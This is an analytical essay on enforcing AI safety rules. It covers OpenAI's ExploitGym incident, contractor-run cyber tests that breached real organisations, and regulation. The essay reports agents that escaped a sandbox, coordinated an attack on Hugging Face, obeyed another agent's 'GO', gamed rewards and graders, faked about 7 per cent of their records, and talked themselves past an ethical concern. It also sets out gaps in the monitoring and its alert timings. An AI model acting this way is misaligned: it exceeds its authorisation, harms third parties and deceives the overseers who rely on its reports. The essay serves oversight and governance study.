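OpenAI had rules against agents using the internet or contacting one another in these tests, and it had set up technical barriers to enforce them. It also had software that monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The software covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that a rule required the software to run on them.

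The Preparedness Framework probably didn't fill the gap. It requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. Only a few employees used the research model, but according to METR the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Whether the experiments were large-scale depends on whether one counts users or agents, and a test may not count as deployment at all. The framework also calls for testing versions of models that almost never refuse, so a team could create this danger while following the policy. European law may have a similar gap, since its reporting rules may not cover the research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

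It is less clear who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI had an incident response plan, and the on-call staff at least had the authority to give advice. Since the attack, the company has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The promise suggests that staff were unsure about these things in June, though OpenAI has not directly admitted it.

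OpenAI was able to stop using a model when it saw a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the attack, describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks. Staff had been using the model internally on a limited basis, and it had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The failures led to new tests and changes in training. OpenAI did not pause the ExploitGym tests in June, perhaps because staff expect a model to behave badly in a hacking test.

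If this reading of the rules is right, every employee could have obeyed them and the tests would still have run without anyone monitoring the agents' reasoning. Clearer wording, more reminders and heavier penalties would have made little difference, because they improve compliance with rules that already apply. OpenAI needed somebody to notice that its monitoring left out one of its riskiest activities, and two employees had done so if the emails to executives were about these tests.

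### The claim that OpenAI underestimated the model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web. Greg Brockman wrote much the same on his blog, The Next Web reports in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Both men are senior executives and have a reason to say that the company misjudged the model rather than that it ignored a warning.

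The explanation is plausible for May. If a company monitors models according to how dangerous it thinks they are, a model that it underestimates gets too little monitoring. This is a particular problem for capability tests, which are meant to find out how dangerous a model is, because OpenAI was guessing the result in order to decide how carefully to monitor the test.

Underestimating the model in May explains much less about what happened in July. By the time the tests restarted, OpenAI knew that agents in them had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, so it had good reason to revise its estimate by 7 July. It repaired the service without adding the monitoring, which suggests that poor communication between teams mattered at least as much as the original forecast. Pressure to keep to the schedule may also have mattered, but no published document shows that it influenced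 the decision to restart.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on an initial assessment that it did not update. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he says staff should reassess a long-running task whenever the agent gains a new ability or tool, and decide again whether to continue it. Alabi was commenting from outside the company a month before it published its full report, but his advice fits the details published later. A rule to reassess after any unauthorised internet access would have required a reassessment in late May.

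### OpenAI's new monitoring requirement

OpenAI announced its main response on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, including in ordinary internal work.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within another 30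 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

Staff could therefore meet both targets and still let a dangerous run continue for an hour after the system first detected it. eWeek reported that such runs stop immediately after the 30-minute check, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects staff to pause them. The company is developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

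The most useful change may be that, under the new procedure, staff are supposed to pause a run after an alert unless they can show that the alert is safe to ignore. In June, the test continued because responders didn't think they had to stop it. An engineer who stops a valuable experiment over a false alarm no longer has to defend the decision alone. The procedure will work only if executives accept some unnecessary pauses.

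OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The figure varies a good deal between tasks and excludes engineers' time and losses from interrupted research.

According to OpenAI, its August monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

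The threshold still depends on OpenAI's estimate of how capable a model is. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new rule would probably have covered it. But if OpenAI wrongly judged another model to be a little weaker than Sol, the rule would leave that model unmonitored during the test that could reveal the mistake. OpenAI could avoid this by monitoring every tool-using model until it has the test results. Its goal of monitoring all work in which models can use tools would also remove the problem, if OpenAI achieves it.

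OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety work, told reporters that it was "very far from everything running back to normal". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company presented these changes and the rewriting of its Preparedness Framework as a broader tightening of standards as models improve, not simply a reaction to the attack.

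### The second pause

Within weeks, OpenAI's latest model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed this in September and said that a review of earlier activity had found other, previously undetected cases of unauthorised access. It again paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns that its researchers had raised.

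The undetected cases are the most troubling part of the disclosure, but what they show depends on when they happened, and the DT Next article does not give dates. Cases from before August would be further evidence of the gap that OpenAI was already trying to close. Later cases would mean that the required monitoring either was not running everywhere or was missing the behaviour it was meant to catch.

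OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in June. It paused training, whereas in June it had repaired one service and carried on, and it held back a product because its researchers objected. But by then executives also had strong outside reasons for caution. The attack had become a public scandal, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear whether executives would make the same decision with less attention and a competitor about to release a better model.

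In July, OpenAI took days to shut down the research model's family. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using these models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which made it easier to stop a run. Because Control Room requires every job to register, it should also make a forgotten job easier to find.

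OpenAI has not published how many serious alerts its monitors have raised since August, or how many of those alerts led staff to pause a run. Those figures would show whether teams follow the new procedure when nobody outside the company is watching, much better than the two pauses do.

### When agents carry out the work

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI told reporters that METR's figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some of the other 500 may have finished their tasks before the attack began, so they did not necessarily refuse to join.

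The agents formed something like an organisation of their own. They divided up the work and made rules for telling one another to wait, stop or reconsider. One agent, which had a larger computing budget than its predecessor, became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. OpenAI's staff had not appointed it and did not know about it.

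Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Neustadt's conditions for a successful command include certainty about who gave the order and no doubt about their right to give it, but this agent obeyed another agent that had no such right. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

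To deal with this, a company's staff have to turn each safety rule into something that affects what agents do, mainly through training, permissions and supervision. Sending the agents the safety policy and disciplining those that ignore it won't work. The company can lock away a model's weights, as OpenAI did with the research model, but that doesn't deter the next model the way a dismissal might deter an employee.

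OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. In one task, the company asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Holmström and Milgrom described a similar problem, in which paying for a measurable result draws effort away from doing the work properly. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also check how an agent completed a task.

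Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules. OpenAI plans to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

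Expecting to be caught did not make the agents more honest. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they had read a public paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get around it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether answers had been obtained by cheating.

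Written instructions do affect agents. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. The real effect could have been larger, because many agents joined after others had shown them how. But seven capable agents could still do serious damage, so OpenAI also needs limits on access that agents can't change, regardless of their instructions or messages from other agents.

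Supervisors can't assume that an agent's records are accurate. Just over 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked. All were small trials, and OpenAI found that none had altered the logs its own monitors used. The records were so long that METR's investigators had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable. A company that supervises thousands of agents has the same difficulty every day, and must check its automated monitors as well as the agents.

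METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine what drove an agent's behaviour and how its training and circumstances produced that behaviour. For the July attack, they would also need to interview the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

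## Contractors, customers and regulators: enforcement without direct command

OpenAI can order its on-call staff to answer an investigator's questions, and it can reassign them if they handle an alert badly. It has no such power over its customers or a contractor's staff, and regulators have no such power over OpenAI. Without that power, rule-makers have to rely on contract terms, control over access and legal penalties. These usually work more slowly than an order and depend more on what the other side discloses.

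### One contractor, four developers

AI developers hire outside firms to test whether their models can break into computer systems, partly because outsiders can build more varied tests than the developer's own staff. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by one such firm, Irregular.

In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Some models failed to reach the fictional target, found real systems online and attacked those instead. They mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

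| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Copied production data from one company, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and broke into other organisations in two more incidents | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | Broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |
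| Meta | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing a password or using credentials found online | September, after a press report |

The test environment belonged to Irregular. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic accepted part of the blame, writing that careful checks by either it or Irregular could have found the open connection, and that it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

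Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to human error and describes the internet access as unintentional. The firm also plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers. This suggests that Irregular and its customers had no reliable shared record of whether a test should have internet access. If so, each could reasonably have thought the other had checked.

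The two companies disagree about how widespread the problem was. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Irregular is right, disabling that scenario removed most of the danger, but if Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how Irregular set up its environments, and any test built the same way needed checking.

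### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but neither company noticed the problem until late July. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help because a model taking a hacking test looks like an attacker even when it behaves properly.

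Sampling would probably have missed the incidents too. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. A random 1 per cent sample of those runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Before July, the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

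Anthropic looked more closely for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It began its review on 23 July and found the three incidents by the next day. The review relied on an AI search that missed some records, and Anthropic found the January incident only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Irregular told the other developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. One customer's review had therefore exposed a problem that affected at least four developers. Because these competitors shared a contractor, the mistake spread among them, but the contractor also knew which companies to warn.

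The public had to wait longer. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said that it had timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. A contractor that depends on a few large customers has little reason to speak before they do. Google confirmed its breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and said that it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

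### What a contractor can't be responsible for

Irregular left the internet connection open, but the developers had trained the models that used it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real.

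Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When staff re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In similar re-runs, the research model usually carried on with its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

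Google reports that its Gemini model stopped in all three Google cases, but Anthropic's re-runs show that one good outcome is weak evidence that a model will behave well consistently. Better contracts can make an open connection less likely, but the developer still has to train its model to behave well when a contractor makes a mistake.

### What each company changed

Anthropic described its changes in the most detail. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

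- By default, the test runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the model itself tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task is possible, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack, and tell it not to use the internet instead of claiming that it can't.
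- Software monitors the run continuously, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Most of these practices are rules, so a tester can tell whether it has followed them. Anthropic resumed outside tests once the practices were in place. This is the most effective enforcement it has described, because a contractor can't test a model it can't access, however it interprets its contract. Anthropic's post gives much more detail on what testers must do than on how the company will check that they do it.

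OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's testing processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, but it did not say what they were. Meta promised a full retrospective and doesn't appear to have published one.

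Irregular disabled the affected test, searched its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its own security assumptions. A critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to check them. Irregular's customers may know more, but organisations that its tests could harm have to rely on the firm's own account.

A developer's strongest threat against a contractor is to take its business elsewhere. That threat is weaker when few firms can do the work and a model can't be released until someone has tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that they looked forward to continuing to work with Irregular. They may be right to continue, since a firm that has just made a serious mistake could be safer than an inexperienced replacement. But other contractors will notice if a failure like this has few consequences for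 Irregular.

Legal liability could raise the cost. None of the four companies Martin contacted (Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) would say whether the affected organisations were considering legal action. Even if a contract makes the tester pay for damage, a small firm can't pay more than it owns, so the developer needs to prevent the damage.

### When the tester is a government body

A separate case that summer involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had given models internet access so they could download tools. It had named some systems as off limits but had not explained how the models could and couldn't use the internet.

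AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and briefly exposed a server containing attack code. According to Martin, Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers.

The test began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The problem at Irregular took much longer to discover, although the models' behaviour may have been easier to spot at AISI. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the transfers. A company can require its own staff to report an incident within the hour, but it has to negotiate that deadline with an outside body. A government institute also has less to lose than a contractor if the developer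 is dissatisfied.

Contractors can also lose control of who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised people had reached its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic's own access controls help little if a vendor's are weaker.

### Usage policies and suspended accounts

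A developer can negotiate detailed terms with a few testers, but it may have millions of customers, so it publishes a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Customers accept the policy when they open an account. Software blocks some forbidden requests as they arrive. Staff and automated systems look for customers who break the rules in other ways, and can warn them, limit what they do or suspend their accounts.

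Developers often suspend a customer only after some of the harm is done. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and they split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The bans could not recover stolen data, and a well-funded group can open new accounts.

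The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the developer detects misuse and how quickly the user can return. Suppose detection takes 10 days and a banned user needs two days to open another account. The user is active for 10 of every 12 days, or 83 per cent of the time. If the developer cuts detection to one day, the share falls to a third. If detection still takes 10 days but identity checks keep the user away for 30 days, the share falls to a quarter. Identity checks also burden every honest customer, which is a reason to reserve them for the most dangerous capabilities.

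Privacy limits enforcement too. Some businesses won't send confidential material to a developer that stores it, but a developer that stores nothing has little to examine when it suspects misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic tries to resolve this with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system can catch misuse it recognises at the time, but patterns that emerge only over several weeks, as in a campaign split into harmless-looking tasks, are probably harder to catch without records.

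Many customers have customers of their own. If a software company builds a product on a developer's model and one of its users breaks the policy, the developer may not know which user it was. Suspending the software company would cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong, so the developer usually needs the company to find and remove the offender. This adds another layer to enforcement, with the usual risk of control loss, and the company may be reluctant to remove a user who pays it well.

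### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone can download a copy, run it on their own computers and pass it on. The developer has no account to suspend and can't see what people ask the model to do.

Developers can attach a licence to a model that forbids certain uses, but they can enforce it only against people they can identify and sue. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta's policy prohibited this, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it could do little about copies it did not control.

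Users can also remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported doing this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer can build better safeguards into its next model, but the old one stays available without them.

The decision to release weights therefore matters more than any rule the developer writes for users afterwards, and it should require stricter approval than the launch of a product the company can switch off. US policy did not reflect this in August 2026. The White House told developers that its planned voluntary testing regime would not apply to open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Releasing weights lets outside researchers study the model and small companies use it without depending on a large one, but these benefits don't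 make a dangerous release easier to reverse.

### Making companies regulate themselves

A regulator can't choose a company's managers, and it knows less about a frontier model than the company that built it. It could prescribe a technology, such as a particular lock on the servers that hold a model's weights. It could require a result, such as keeping harm below a set limit. Or it could require the company to make a plan for controlling its risks and follow it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation in a 2003 article of that name.

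Food safety is one example. A food processor has to work out where contamination could occur, choose points at which to control it, monitor those points and keep records. A fish cannery and a juice factory will have different plans, and inspectors can check whether each one follows its own.

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries in which companies differ from one another and regulators can't easily measure the result they want. If companies are alike, the regulator can prescribe a technology, and if it can easily measure the harm, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions well. The companies' models and products differ, and nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney.

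The main risk of requiring plans is that a company writes one to satisfy the regulator and changes nothing else. Some evidence suggests that planning requirements can still work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared manufacturing plants in American states that required pollution prevention plans with plants in states that didn't. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, although the effect seems to have faded after about six years. But those plants could save money by wasting fewer chemicals. An AI company that delays a new model usually loses money, so it has less reason to act on its plan.

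### The European, Californian and New York rules

European and American law on frontier AI now relies heavily on this approach.

| Law | Main management duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, which companies can meet partly through Commitment 8 of the code of practice | Assign responsibility for severe risks, provide enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
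| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | From 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Commitment 8 comes closest to prescribing how a company organises itself. Under it, a company should have someone to oversee severe risks at board level, managers who own those risks, other staff who support and monitor the managers, and people who provide assurance that the system works. This resembles the three lines of defence that auditors use. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, which addresses Kaufman's second reason for non-compliance, that subordinates can't do what their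 superiors want.

The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who set a good example, staff who can challenge decisions, and pay and incentives that don't encourage excessive risk. A regulator can much more easily check whether a company has appointed a head of risk than whether engineers feel free to contradict her. The code suggests anonymous staff surveys, which would help, although employees who distrust their managers may also distrust the survey.

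The duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show it another way.

The main duties in California's law apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some information about models that no customer has seen, but the developers write them.

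For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest Californian fine would be $1 million per violation. If delaying a launch would cost the company $10 million, a single Californian fine would not deter a purely self-interested executive, even if the state were certain to impose it. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though several violations would cost more and a public lawsuit could hurt the company in other ways.

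Illinois has added an audit requirement. Audits give the state another source of evidence on whether a company follows its own framework, provided the auditors can examine daily work as well as policies.

### Protection for employees who report

Regulators depend on insiders for much of what they can't observe, so California's law also forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

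These provisions partly fix the weaknesses of a channel run by executives, because directors have to be told about reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a colleague bypass a test may not be covered, and neither would an engineer at a contractor such as Irregular. Other whistleblower laws may protect them, but they would need legal advice to find out.

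The law covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem, not messages to a journalist or an independent safety researcher. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, employees have good reason to learn that distinction before they write to anyone outside the company.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble duties in management-based laws, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps political displeasure.

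Companies can agree to a voluntary accord quickly, and it can influence what they do. Anthropic cited its pledge under the accord when it announced that METR would receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. But Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators more than two weeks before signing, so it might well have taken these steps without the accord.

A voluntary promise may not be enough to make a developer publish safety information on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and explain its risk assessments. In March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), and British lawmakers accused it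 of a breach of trust. Google said that it had tested the model before release. The promise probably did some good, because critics could point to it.

Companies also control much of what voluntary reviewers can tell the public. METR examined internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe that acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He may be right about the risk, but the company decides what to redact. A law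 could give that decision to a regulator, which could read the unredacted version and overrule a redaction that only spared the company embarrassment.

### When policy and practice separate

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them to, and benefit from looking responsible whether or not the procedures help. When a procedure conflicts with getting the work done, the organisation can keep it on paper and let staff work around it. Managers then avoid close inspection because it would reveal the gap.

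A company's written policy and its actual work can diverge without anyone lying. A safety officer may believe in a policy that an engineering team has stopped following, and the team may think its own methods are safer. Management-based regulation is especially vulnerable to this decoupling because it requires plans and records, which a company can produce without changing its work.

An example from outside frontier AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

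In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues reported an early check on compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others could privately decide that theirs fell outside the law because it did not replace or substantially assist a human decision, much as a product team can decide that its change is not a new deployment. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or doesn't need an audit.

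The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

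Complaints were unlikely to work well here, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software played a part. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms depend on people noticing that a violation has hurt them. The department could have searched for violations more actively, but it lacked technical expertise and didn't consult the city's own technology office.

The city's conduct supports Meyer and Rowan's theory more clearly than the employers' does. The city had a law, a responsible department and a complaints procedure, but very little enforcement. Decoupled employers would at least have published the formal documents, but most employers in the 2024 study had not. They may have found it easier to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

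Even the employers who published audits had not necessarily changed anything, because the law requires an employer to measure and publish differences between groups but doesn't itself require it to stop using a tool that performs badly. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones. If the department finds the violations, a year of them could cost an employer over $500,000, since each day can count separately.

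### One office and many agencies

The US government has a similar problem internally. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues instructions to federal agencies, which have their own leaders, laws and priorities. In April 2025 its memorandum M-25-21 set rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They were supposed to stop using systems that did not comply.

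An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Some flexibility is sensible, because suspending a system that detects fraud or disease could do more harm than a late assessment. But the memorandum also requires these officers to promote the use of AI, so the official who grants a waiver has a reason to want the system running.

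One early case suggests that agencies may deploy AI systems before assessing them. In January 2026, Wired reported on the Department of Homeland Security's published list of AI systems, which included Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by immigration officers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed the app as high-impact and already deployed, but had not completed its impact assessment. The general deadline was still about two months away, so the agency had not necessarily missed it. But OMB wanted the assessment done first, to help an agency decide whether to use the system at all.

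Agencies had struggled with simpler instructions. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined two executive orders and a law on federal AI. They could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' lists of AI systems and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it, but OMB can't easily supervise systems that an agency has left off its list.

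OMB has more influence over agencies than most regulators have over companies, because it reviews their budget requests. But it can't easily use that power to respond to a missed assessment. Cutting the budget of an agency that pays benefits would hurt the people who depend on them long before it affected the official who failed to complete the assessment.
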